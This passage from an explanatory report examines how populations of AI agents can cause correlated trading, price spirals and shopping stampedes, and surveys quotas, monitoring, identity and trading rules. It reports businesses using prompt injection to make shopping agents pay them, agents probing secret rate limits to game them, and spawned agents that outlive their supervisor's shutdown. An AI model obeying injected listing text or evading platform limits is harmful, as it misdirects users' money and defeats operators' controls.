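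Some models kept the price near 60, while others produced bubbles much like those in the human experiments. Mixed markets were the least predictable. With the same set-up, some runs stayed stable and others went through repeated bubbles, sometimes even when most of the agents would not have formed a bubble on their own. Advanced models that had priced the asset sensibly among copies of themselves began to follow trends when other agents did. This could earn them more but also make the price more volatile.

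These results seem to contradict Hansen and Lee's, but the two experiments rewarded different things. Hansen and Lee's agents profited from judging the asset's value. Saxena and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting the next price, which depends on what the others expect, so an agent that ignored the crowd would earn less. Both kinds of reward exist in real markets. An investor who plans to hold a share for years cares mostly about its value, while someone who will sell it this afternoon needs to guess what others will pay.

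Instructions can also determine whether agents follow a trend. In the simulated stock market of *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), prompts told agents to act as, for example, value investors, who look for underpriced shares, or momentum traders, who buy rising ones. The agents stuck to these roles even when they lost money. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that prompts aimed at particular trading habits made bubbles considerably larger or smaller. If a popular trading app gives all its agents the same advice about when to sell at a loss, their orders may therefore be correlated even if they run on different models.

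Selling into a falling market is the most worrying of these habits, because it can create the kind of loop that worsened the 2010 crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how three models traded a single position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. When 400 of the agents used a model that sold as prices fell, a crash about the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the additional fall.

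Markets of language models may also be worse than human markets at finding a price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examined double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Prices ended up further from the level at which supply matches demand when the traders were language models than when they were people.

### How much a mix of models would help

The quiz experiments in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* allow a rough estimate of how much a mix of models could reduce shared errors among the 100 traders. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. Under the variance formula for correlated agents, the number of traders who err on a given day then has a standard deviation of about 25 if they all use the same model and about 19 if each uses a different one.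 The standard deviation would be 3 if traders erred independently and 30 if they always erred together. Giving every trader a different model would therefore close only a small part of the gap to independence. However, the quiz used questions that many people get wrong, which may exaggerate how often models share errors.

Assigning each agent a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Assigning roles is cheaper than using several models, but it requires one operator to do it, because separate traders who each want the best forecast have little reason to make their forecasts differ from one another's.

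Part of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation between errors from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent. A trader choosing between the two versions would pick the more accurate one, but the extra risk of everyone being wrong together would fall on the whole market, an externality like the one on Hardin's pasture.

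Buying models from different companies may help even less, since *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found no significant effect of a shared provider. But that comparison used only seven models, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The paper also estimates that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in the part of their trading that the gap between price and true value doesn't explain.

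### What regulators have observed and what they fear

People already use language models to make investment decisions. Hansen and Lee cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT outages affected trading. An outage is a useful natural experiment because it takes the tool away from everyone at once, though most of those affected were probably people asking a chatbot for help rather than agents placing orders. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. That figure doesn't show how much the agents trade or how many would respond to the same news in the same way.

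Correlated selling could also start with financial advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a future in which millions of people use wealth-management agents that run on the same few models and sell at the same time.

Official warnings are mostly about what could happen. Hansen and Lee note that the International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report listed herding among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. That year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, emphasised that firms depend on a few model providers and might behave alike. The Bank of England raised concerns about market concentration in 2025. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 it warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about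 herding and correlated decisions by trading agents.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Barr (2025) called his two scenarios for AI hypothetical. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board on how AI might make financial firms behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

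The Financial Stability Board is concerned about shared models and the IMF about herding, so evidence that models rarely copy others is much more relevant to the IMF's concern than to the Board's. Hansen and Lee make this distinction and leave the effects of shared models to other researchers.

None of these experiments or warnings shows that language-model agents have disrupted any real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls flash crashes among such agents "mechanistically plausible" and says that studies of the agents' combined effect on markets at scale are lacking. In the March 2026 draft of their paper, Hansen and Lee wrote that the effects of adoption were "yet to be seen".

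Such a disruption would be hard to recognise. Agents that all sold within the same minute might have reacted to a falling price, shared a model's mistake or responded correctly to bad news. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which model and instructions produced each order, and what the agent had read before placing it. Ordinary trading records don't contain that information.

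## Shopping and pricing agents in online marketplaces

In April 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology book, was on sale on Amazon for $23,698,655.93. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) attributed the price to two booksellers' pricing programs, neither of them an AI agent, which were reacting to each other. An outsider could work out this cause just by watching the page, whereas stock exchanges' records rarely show why many programs acted alike.

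### Two programs and a book about flies

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a researcher in his Berkeley lab went to buy the book and found two new copies, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen tracked the prices and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

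Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of 27 per cent a day. At that rate a price doubles in about three days. Ten rounds raise the price of the cheaper copy from $1.73 million to about $18.65 million, which is what it cost on 18 April, when the price of bordeebook's copy peaked.

If one seller sets its price at a times its rival's and the rival responds with b times that price, a starting price p becomes p(ab)ⁿ after n rounds. Prices grow without limit when ab is greater than 1 and shrink towards zero when it is less than 1. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1 per cent, ab is 0.9801 and their prices halve in about 35 rounds, unless one of them has set a minimum price.

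Each rule made sense for its seller. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings. To fill an order, it would have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed to charge more than profnath. If a person had fixed profnath's price at $100, bordeebook would have set its own at $127.06 and kept it there.

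A price cap in either program would have stopped the spiral. If profnath had never charged more than $200, bordeebook would have stopped at about $254. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, probably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. The episode did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

### When every buyer follows the lowest price

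The two booksellers' programs took no account of demand. Buyers' agents could create a different loop when sellers adjust their prices to demand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market such as insurance or energy with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to whichever rival is now cheapest, and the cycle repeats.

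A small model can show how large the swings might be in this scenario, for which Reid and colleagues give no numbers. Two identical sellers share 1,000 buyers. At the start of each round, each seller sets its price based on how many customers it had in the previous round, so the busier seller charges more. A fraction f of all buyers then reconsider and choose the cheaper seller, while the rest stay with their current seller.

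Let s be the busier seller's share. Nobody joins it and a fraction f of its customers leave, so it keeps (1 − f)s. Once the pattern has settled, the sellers swap places every round, and the share that the busier seller keeps must equal the quieter seller's old share:

(1 − f)s = 1 − s, which gives s = 1/(2 − f)

The quieter seller's share is then (1 − f)/(2 − f).

| Buyers who reconsider each round | Busier seller | Quieter seller |
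|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% |

When all the buyers reconsider, each seller has 1,000 customers in one round and none in the next. When a tenth of them do, about 53 buyers switch sellers each round, and a seller might hardly notice.

The buyers have no reason to stop switching sellers together. Suppose each of the two sellers charges $10 plus $4 times its share of buyers in the previous round. If the buyers split evenly, everyone pays $12. If they all switch every round, they pay $10, because the seller they switch to had no customers in the previous round. The sellers bear the cost, because each needs enough capacity to serve all 1,000 buyers in one round and has no customers in the next. Sellers would presumably raise their prices or limit orders eventually.

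Staggering buyers' decisions lowers f, which makes the swings smaller. If buyers sign one-year contracts and renewals are spread evenly over twelve monthly rounds, f is about 0.08 and the shares swing only between 52 and 48 per cent. But staggering helps only if prices change between one group's decision and the next. If a tenth of the buyers decide every hour and sellers update prices every ten hours, all ten groups see the same price and the effect is the same as if they had decided together.

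Switching costs can end the swings. With the prices above, the price gap between the two sellers in the settled pattern is 4f/(2 − f) dollars, where f is the share of buyers who reconsider. The gap is $4 if everyone reconsiders, $1.33 if half do and 21 cents if a tenth do. If buyers think it isn't worth switching to save 25 cents or less, they stay put in the last case. But a seller can then charge 25 cents more than its rival without losing anyone.

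People rarely compare energy tariffs and dislike filling in forms. An agent can compare tariffs every day and fill in the forms itself, which raises f and makes switching easier.

But the result depends on strong assumptions, chiefly that prices lag behind demand. If sellers adjusted their prices after every order, 1,000 buyers arriving one at a time would divide almost evenly between them, because each would choose whichever seller was cheapest at that moment. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays before a transaction partly to give sellers time to respond. The model also assumes that sellers charge more as they serve more customers. That is plausible for delivery slots or hotel rooms but not for downloads, where everyone could move to the cheapest seller and stay. Finally, buyers in the basic model switch as readily for one cent as for ten dollars. If fewer switched when the price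 gap was small, the swings could fade out on their own.

### Magentic Marketplace

The switching model assumes that agents look for the lowest price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models shop. In its simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, a customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. Each business has its own agent, which answers questions and makes the offers.

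The customers wanted meals from Mexican restaurants or work from building contractors. A typical request named one to three items and one or two further requirements, such as live music or outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for a suitable meal was $22 better off, while one who paid $18 at a restaurant without the requested live music lost $18. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the data was invented. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

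The experiments covered six commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and three smaller open models. When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result for their customers. When agents had to write their own queries and go through pages of results, the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements.

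When the shopping agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many results they received. Gemini contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better purchases.

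Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that answers first. The advantage was only 4.5-fold in the least extreme case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

It is less clear how much customers lose when agents take the first offer. In a related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the timing test were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that pays before other offers arrive may miss a better one, and the poor results with long lists suggest that this sometimes matters. In such a market, a restaurant may gain more from answering a second sooner than from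 improving its food or cutting its prices.

Unlike the buyers in the switching model, these agents would not rush to the cheapest seller, because most would never find out which one it was. They might all go to the fastest instead. If the same business is always fastest, it could keep most of the customers round after round, which is steadier than the swings in the model but no better for competition.

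Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics. With GPT-4o and two of the open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the dishonest business. One doctored listing could therefore redirect everyone whose agent runs on a vulnerable model at about the same time.

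The experiments provide little evidence about crashes. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static, meaning that neither the agents nor the market had to adapt to earlier purchases. A surge of orders in one round could not raise prices in the next, so the experiments lacked the feedback loop that drives the swings in the switching model.

### Real goods and scarce goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial in which agents bought and sold real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

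Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

People represented by Haiku didn't notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. If this holds more widely, competition may not drive out weaker agents, because their users won't notice the worse deals. However, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Each second-hand item also sold only once, so buyers could not switch back and forth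 between sellers.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which ten shopping agents competed for ten different headphones, with only one of each available. A matching procedure tried to give each agent a product that suited its user. When all the users had mainstream tastes, the ten agents favoured products of above-average appeal, but only six products had it, and the procedure found no suitable match. When four of the ten users had contrary tastes instead, the procedure achieved 99.1 per cent of the highest possible total benefit.

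This is a problem of poor allocation rather than a crash, and human shoppers with the same tastes would cause it too. Agents could make it more common if they fill the gaps in vague requests in the same way. Ten people who each ask for "good headphones" may have different things in mind, but if their agents are all copies of one model, they may all choose the same pair.

### How much agents actually buy

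Agents still do very little online shopping. The research firm eMarketer, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), forecast that purchases completed entirely through agents would reach $1.44 billion in the United States in 2026. That would be less than a tenth of the $15.6 billion that US online shops took on Cyber Monday alone, according to Adobe figures in etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026).

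A survey by Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that about 8 per cent of shoppers had ever let an AI agent buy something for them (KTVU, *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*). IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that 31 per cent had tried some kind of personal agent. Most use AI tools to find products and compare prices, then pay themselves.

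Larger figures measure AI's influence on sales, and a sale can count as influenced if an AI tool only recommended the product. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence 21 per cent of online sales in the week around Black Friday, or $75.8 billion worldwide. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support a similar claim that Salesforce had made a year earlier.

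Adobe reported that visitors from AI services were 72 per cent more likely to buy on Cyber Monday than other visitors. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that these visitors were people who clicked a link in an AI tool, and that Adobe did not disclose what share of all visits they made up. Adobe also sells a product that helps brands appear in AI answers. But Quantum Metric, another analytics company, found that 3.01 per cent of visits from AI tools led to a purchase over the five days before Cyber Monday, compared with 3.82 per cent of all visits.

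Automated programs visit online shops far more often than they buy from them. Salesforce expected 20 per cent of holiday shopping traffic to be non-human, which includes agents and all other automated tools. Shopping agents placed far fewer orders than people, according to etailment. For now, a retailer is more likely to notice the server load than any effect on its prices.

Shoppers and shops are also limiting what agents can do. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67 per cent of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. A review step probably also makes it less likely that many agents will buy at once, because people approve purchases at different times of day.

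Nobody appears to have documented a stampede of consumers' agents. Reid and colleagues present theirs as a hypothetical, and their real-market example is the flash crash of 2010. A stampede would be hard to detect while agents make so few purchases. Suppose agents are 2 per cent of buyers and all switch to whichever of two sellers is cheaper, while the other buyers stay evenly split. Each seller's share then moves only between 49 and 51 per cent. The lack of a documented stampede is therefore weak evidence about a market in which agents do half the buying. Scarce goods are an exception, since a few dozen agents could buy the last tickets for a concert without noticeably affecting the wider market.

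### The case that agents make markets work better

Economists have long thought it good for buyers to compare prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents may search more easily than people do, or know more about what is available, and that either advantage can intensify competition.

Suppose two shops each pay $10 for an item, charge $15 and sell 50 a day, for a daily profit of $250 each. If each customer checks only one shop, a shop that cuts its price to $14 earns $200 and gains no customers. If every customer's agent checks both shops, the same cut brings in all 100 customers and raises the shop's profit to $400. The other shop then has to cut its price too, and customers pay less.

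*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a model in which a shopping agent can lower the prices of both products on a platform, leaving every consumer at least as well off. Under other conditions, one price falls while the other rises, and people who prefer the product that becomes more expensive may be worse off.

Buyers who compare prices can also steady a market. An agent looking for *The Making of a Fly* would have ignored the million-dollar copies and bought a used one. That purchase alone would not have stopped the spiral, because neither seller's program used sales data to set prices, but a program that did would have had good reason to lower its price. In the switching model, comparison balances the two sellers when prices keep up with orders but produces swings when prices lag, so its effect depends partly on how quickly sellers update their prices.

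Sellers' programs can compare prices too, which weakens the argument about competition. Suppose a rival matches the shop's cut to $14 after one day. The shop gains $150 that day, but from then on both shops earn $200 a day instead of $250, so the gain is gone after three more days. If the rival took a month to react, the shop would gain $4,500 before then. Fast pricing programs therefore give sellers less reason to cut prices, and a program may learn this from experience, without any agreement or instruction.

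A study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after stations with only one or two competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but research cited in *An Economy of AI Agents* found that independent AI agents also settled on prices above the competitive level in laboratory pricing games. Such prices could be very stable, so a market without swings or crashes may still be bad for buyers.

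Private bargaining between agents might help, because a seller's program can't match a discount it doesn't have data on. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) lists the interaction between buyers' and sellers' agents among its open questions. The benefit may depend largely on whether buyers' agents compare offers. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to accept the first offer, and an agent that does this never receives a second seller's discount.

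## Who can prevent these failures, and by what means

A shopping agent that compares more offers helps its own user, but it can't stop thousands of other agents from switching sellers in the same minute. Only someone with power over all of them could do that, and often no one has that power. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, distinguish three settings by the rules that bind the agents.

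When one organisation runs all the agents and they use up a shared pool of credits, as can happen with Copilot's business plans, the organisation can fix this alone by setting budgets.

In the second case, several organisations send agents into a shared environment, under rules that they agree on or a platform imposes. No organisation controls another's agents, but the platform can slow or exclude any of them. In the third case, agents meet on the open internet, which no one governs as a whole. An organisation can restrict its own agents there and distrust everyone else's, but wider controls depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure that mostly don't exist yet.

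The same website can fall under both the second and third settings. Reid and colleagues place customers who log in and follow the terms of use in the second, and anonymous visitors in the third. GitHub, for example, can cap an account holder's pull requests, but it cannot limit an anonymous scraper this way.

### Whether restraint loses out

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't protect a shared resource, because an organisation whose agents hold back is "quickly out-extracted" by the others. They don't cite a test of this claim.

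One operator's restraint may not stop a shared resource from running out. Suppose ten operators share a limit of 1,000 requests a day and each wants 200. If all of them take what they can, each gets 100. If one limits itself to 50, it gives up half its share, but the other nine then take about 106 each and the pool still runs out.

Restraint disappears over time, however, only if the operators who take more also grow or attract imitators. This happened in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where the share of users with the group-minded instruction fell to 19 per cent in groups of 64. Users did not always copy whoever earned more, but they tended to, and even this moderate pressure was enough to reduce restraint.

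Experiments with pairs of agents often give the opposite result. Many use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do badly if both cheat. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an earlier study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which cooperative strategies usually took over populations that started out balanced. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), cooperative programs written by language models also succeeded at this game. This may be because they used "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a partner that cheats gains once and then loses that cooperation.

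Agents that share a server can't retaliate in this way, because an operator that responds to overuse by sending more requests slows down everyone, including those who held back.

Whether agents cooperate can also depend on the model they run on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to help one another, and the more successful half survived each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and showed no reliable increase among Gemini 1.5 agents.

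Rules can reverse the pressure. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models played several such games under mechanisms such as binding contracts or reputations. As better-performing models spread through the population, cooperative outcomes rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. In one game with contracts, a Qwen model ranked second when all the models were equally common but second to last after selection, possibly because its early success depended on models that later disappeared from the population.

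The claim therefore looks right for large groups of strangers without enforcement, but too broad as a general rule. Restraint should also last longer where it requires little sacrifice. Running a backup at a random minute instead of on the hour has almost no downside, and if popular software does this by default, few people will change it. Precautions with larger downsides are harder to sustain. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive than its rivals, and suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

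### Quotas and prices

Reid and colleagues want platforms to control consumption through quotas, rationing or prices. For a quota to prevent overload, the platform has to count each agent's use over a short enough period. Suppose 10,000 agents share a server that can handle 150 requests a second. A quota of 54 requests an hour each keeps the hourly total within capacity, but if every agent sends its first request on the hour, 10,000 arrive in one second. A quota for each second would prevent that, but would leave most of the server idle whenever most agents had nothing to send. Either quota would be hardest on people with an unusual amount of urgent work.

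A price should ideally equal the harm that a request does to others, which changes with the load. In the queue described for curl's maintainers, a reviewer or server that completes 10 requests per unit of time and receives λ makes each one wait 1/(10 − λ). Adding one more request imposes a total delay on the others of

λ/(10 − λ)²

One more request delays the others by a total of 2 seconds when requests arrive at λ = 8 per second, and by 38 seconds when λ = 9.5. The fee therefore needs to be 19 times as high when the load is less than a fifth higher, so a flat price per request will be far too low at busy times or far too high at quiet ones.

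Heavy users pay most under this system and, as with metered AI plans, people with little money may be shut out. Pricing can also move a rush instead of preventing it, for example if thousands of agents see the price drop at 2 a.m. and all start their postponed jobs.

Some harms are difficult to price. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a fee for agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, because this makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and low for a new fact. But repetition is sometimes useful, as the paper acknowledges, so each database would need its own measure of value.

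### Delays before transactions

A mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase would give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. To choose the length of the delay, a platform needs to know how long sellers take to adjust their prices or add stock. Waiting hardly matters to the buyer of an energy contract, but it may matter a lot to someone who wants the last seat on tonight's train.

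A fixed delay does not spread out purchases, just as a fixed wait between retries does not spread out requests. Agents that all decide at 10:00 and wait ten minutes will all buy at 10:10, unless the platform varies the delay at random. A fixed delay is still useful if the platform can see the pending orders, because sellers then have ten minutes' warning.

Without that information, a delay can make swings worse. The marketplace model in the previous section swung because prices lagged behind demand, and delaying orders adds to that lag. Reid and colleagues expect delays to damp such loops, but that depends on sellers seeing the orders early and being able to respond. If buyers can also cancel for free while they wait, their agents may place orders with every seller and keep only one, as in the town where assistants book every restaurant table.

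### Watching the whole population

No single participant can see that thousands of others are doing the same thing, so Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population. A single service may need only its total requests per second to do this. If many agents act independently and each is rarely active, the variance of that total is about equal to its mean. In the example from the first section, both were about 100. If the variance is 10,000 instead, something is making the agents act together, and the operator can detect this without identifying any of them.

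The method has two weaknesses. Ordinary daily rhythms also raise the variance, so the operator has to compare seconds within short periods. The measure can also look normal until the system fails. If a shared trigger sets off all the agents in one second out of 10,000, an hour of monitoring has a 70 per cent chance of missing it.

Monitoring across several companies is harder because it requires them to share information about their customers and plans, although they may be able to limit what they share. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the banking network, in which 13 banks detected fraud better by sharing patterns instead of customer data. In open environments, however, there is no intermediary between the agents to collect the data, and nobody has agreed to pay for it.

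As with trading agents, even good data on correlated behaviour can't show whether the crowd is making a mistake.

### Staged limits

Platforms can respond automatically when these measurements cross a threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a sequence of responses that starts with rate limits or higher transaction costs for the fastest agents, or for one part of a market, and ends with a pause on all non-essential activity. Triggers could include a jump in the number of transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of a resource. Full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

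Starting with a small intervention limits the harm from false alarms. If a rule is triggered by mistake and slows a few agents for a minute, hardly anyone will mind, but a full stop that lasts until an investigator has an answer would be worse than many of the failures it prevents. Most of the harm would fall on the people whose work it interrupts, including those whose agents did nothing unusual.

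The limits can also move a failure elsewhere, because agents that one service turns away may all go to another. Operators would need to coordinate to prevent this, but Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought them together. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other people's business.

### Whether to hide the thresholds

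Reid and colleagues say participants should not know what triggers the limits, because their agents would game the triggers. If everyone knows throttling starts at 90 per cent of capacity, an agent that sees usage at 88 per cent has a reason to grab what it needs immediately. China's stock market had a similar problem in 2016 with its public threshold for halting trading.

Secret limits make it harder for customers to plan how they use a service. A hospital that uses an agent to order supplies, for example, needs to know whether it can place 500 orders in an hour. Customers also can't check whether a secret rule favours the platform's own agents.

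A request limit may not stay secret for long either. If an agent's limit is between 1 and 1,000 requests, the agent can find it by testing the middle of the range and repeatedly halving what remains. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Developers who keep well within the rules would be the last to learn the limit. Varying the limit at random makes it harder to find but also makes the service less predictable.

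A platform would probably do better to publish each customer's allowance and hide only the service-wide trigger. It could also warn customers without revealing the number. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents receive notices that they are clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated, with advice on how to recover. An agent could still increase its activity until its status changed, but by then the platform would be watching it.

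### Fifty identities, 500 actions

A quota works only if the platform can tell users apart. If each agent may take 10 actions a day, an operator who registers 50 agents gets 500. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when someone uses fake identities to pose as many independent parties, but an operator who openly runs 50 agents gets around the quota just as well. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. If those were all the owners, they had 88 agents each on average, enough for about 880 actions a day under the same quota.

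A limit on each account covers all the agents that use that account, but it fails if people can open more accounts with only an email address. Charging for new accounts helps as long as the charge exceeds what the extra actions are worth. If an account costs $1 and allows 10 actions in the one day it lasts, the charge adds 10 cents to the cost of each action. That would deter most spam, but not someone buying concert tickets to resell.

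A limit per accountable person is the hardest to evade. Under proof of personhood, each human could get at most one basic credential, and all of that person's agents would share its allowance. The usual identity checks rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which some people don't have. They can also let a website link everything a person reads to a name. Cryptographic credentials could reduce that risk by proving only that someone is a real person who still has some of today's allowance. But they wouldn't stop people from renting out their credentials.

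A firm with 5,000 employees may be one accountable party in law, but it can't operate on one person's allowance. If its allowance grows with its size, someone has to verify the size, and an owner can split one business into several.

Charging for every action removes much of the advantage of splitting activity across accounts, because 500 actions cost the same from one account as from 50. Giving each account a free allowance restores that advantage. If each account gets 10 free actions and then pays a cent for each additional one, 500 actions cost $4.90 from one account and nothing from 50.

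### Agent identity in 2026

In August 2026 Reid and colleagues found that most of the technology for identifying agents existed, but no widely trusted body issued the credentials. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which let anyone check a claim without contacting a central database, are mature web standards. Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent sign its requests to a website, is still a draft and works only where both the agent and the website have adopted it.

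Companies that sell agents can issue identities to those agents, but people who run open-source agents on their own computers have no equivalent way to get identities for them. Reid and colleagues compare agent identities with the certificates that secure websites, which became nearly universal after a free service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically. No one has set up such a service for agents.

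Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because without a central register there is no reliable way to tell every website that the credential is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

Payment companies have got further, because they already know who holds each card. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. This helps with limits on purchases but not with crawlers that don't buy anything.

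### Legal duties on firms that trade by algorithm

Financial law shows what regulators can require when they know who runs the programs. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule. It requires brokers to check their own and their customers' orders before these reach US exchanges, and to block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must control these checks themselves, so customers can't switch them off.

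A rule requiring checks does not guarantee that they work. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and fined it $12 million.

The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, are more detailed than the US rule. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their programs before using them and check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages of the previous six months. They must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The US rule does not specifically require a kill switch, though many exchanges and brokers provide one.

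EU exchanges must be able to slow or halt trading, and they must limit how many orders a member may place for each completed trade. Members must mark orders that come from an algorithm and identify both the algorithm and the person responsible. This gives exchanges and regulators much of the information they need to monitor populations of trading agents.

Limits on each firm might not have prevented the flash crash, because the fund manager could afford its sale and its program followed its instructions. Rules for the exchange have to address the combined effect of many orders that are each permitted.

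### What would carry over to software services and shops

The limit on orders per trade would suit the restaurant example. A booking site could cap how many reservations a customer may cancel for each meal they attend, as long as it can recognise the customer.

A kill switch would also be useful, but it has to stop everything an agent has started. Reid and colleagues describe cases where an organisation shuts down a supervising agent but the agents created by that supervisor keep running. Tests of single agents carry over less well to populations, because an agent that behaves perfectly alone may still cause trouble among 10,000 copies. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared test environments, though someone would have to build and pay for them.

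The nearest equivalent of a broker is the company that runs the agent product or its model. If 10,000 of its customers' agents each send one request to the same small website, the requests look unrelated to the website's operator, but the company may be able to see that they all come from its product. It could cap the agents' combined traffic to any one site. However, the company has little reason to do this voluntarily, because it would pay for the cap and lose some performance while the website got the benefit. An open-source agent on someone's own computer may have no such company behind it.

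Licensing is the largest difference between exchanges and public websites. An exchange has a limited number of members and can end a member's direct access to its market by expelling it. A public website has to serve strangers, and a rule that only registered agents may visit would shut out hobbyists and researchers along with careless operators. The full duties of a trading firm would also be too much for a corner shop with a booking page. Those duties make more sense for the few companies whose products send the most traffic.

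### Whether AI law covers the combined effect

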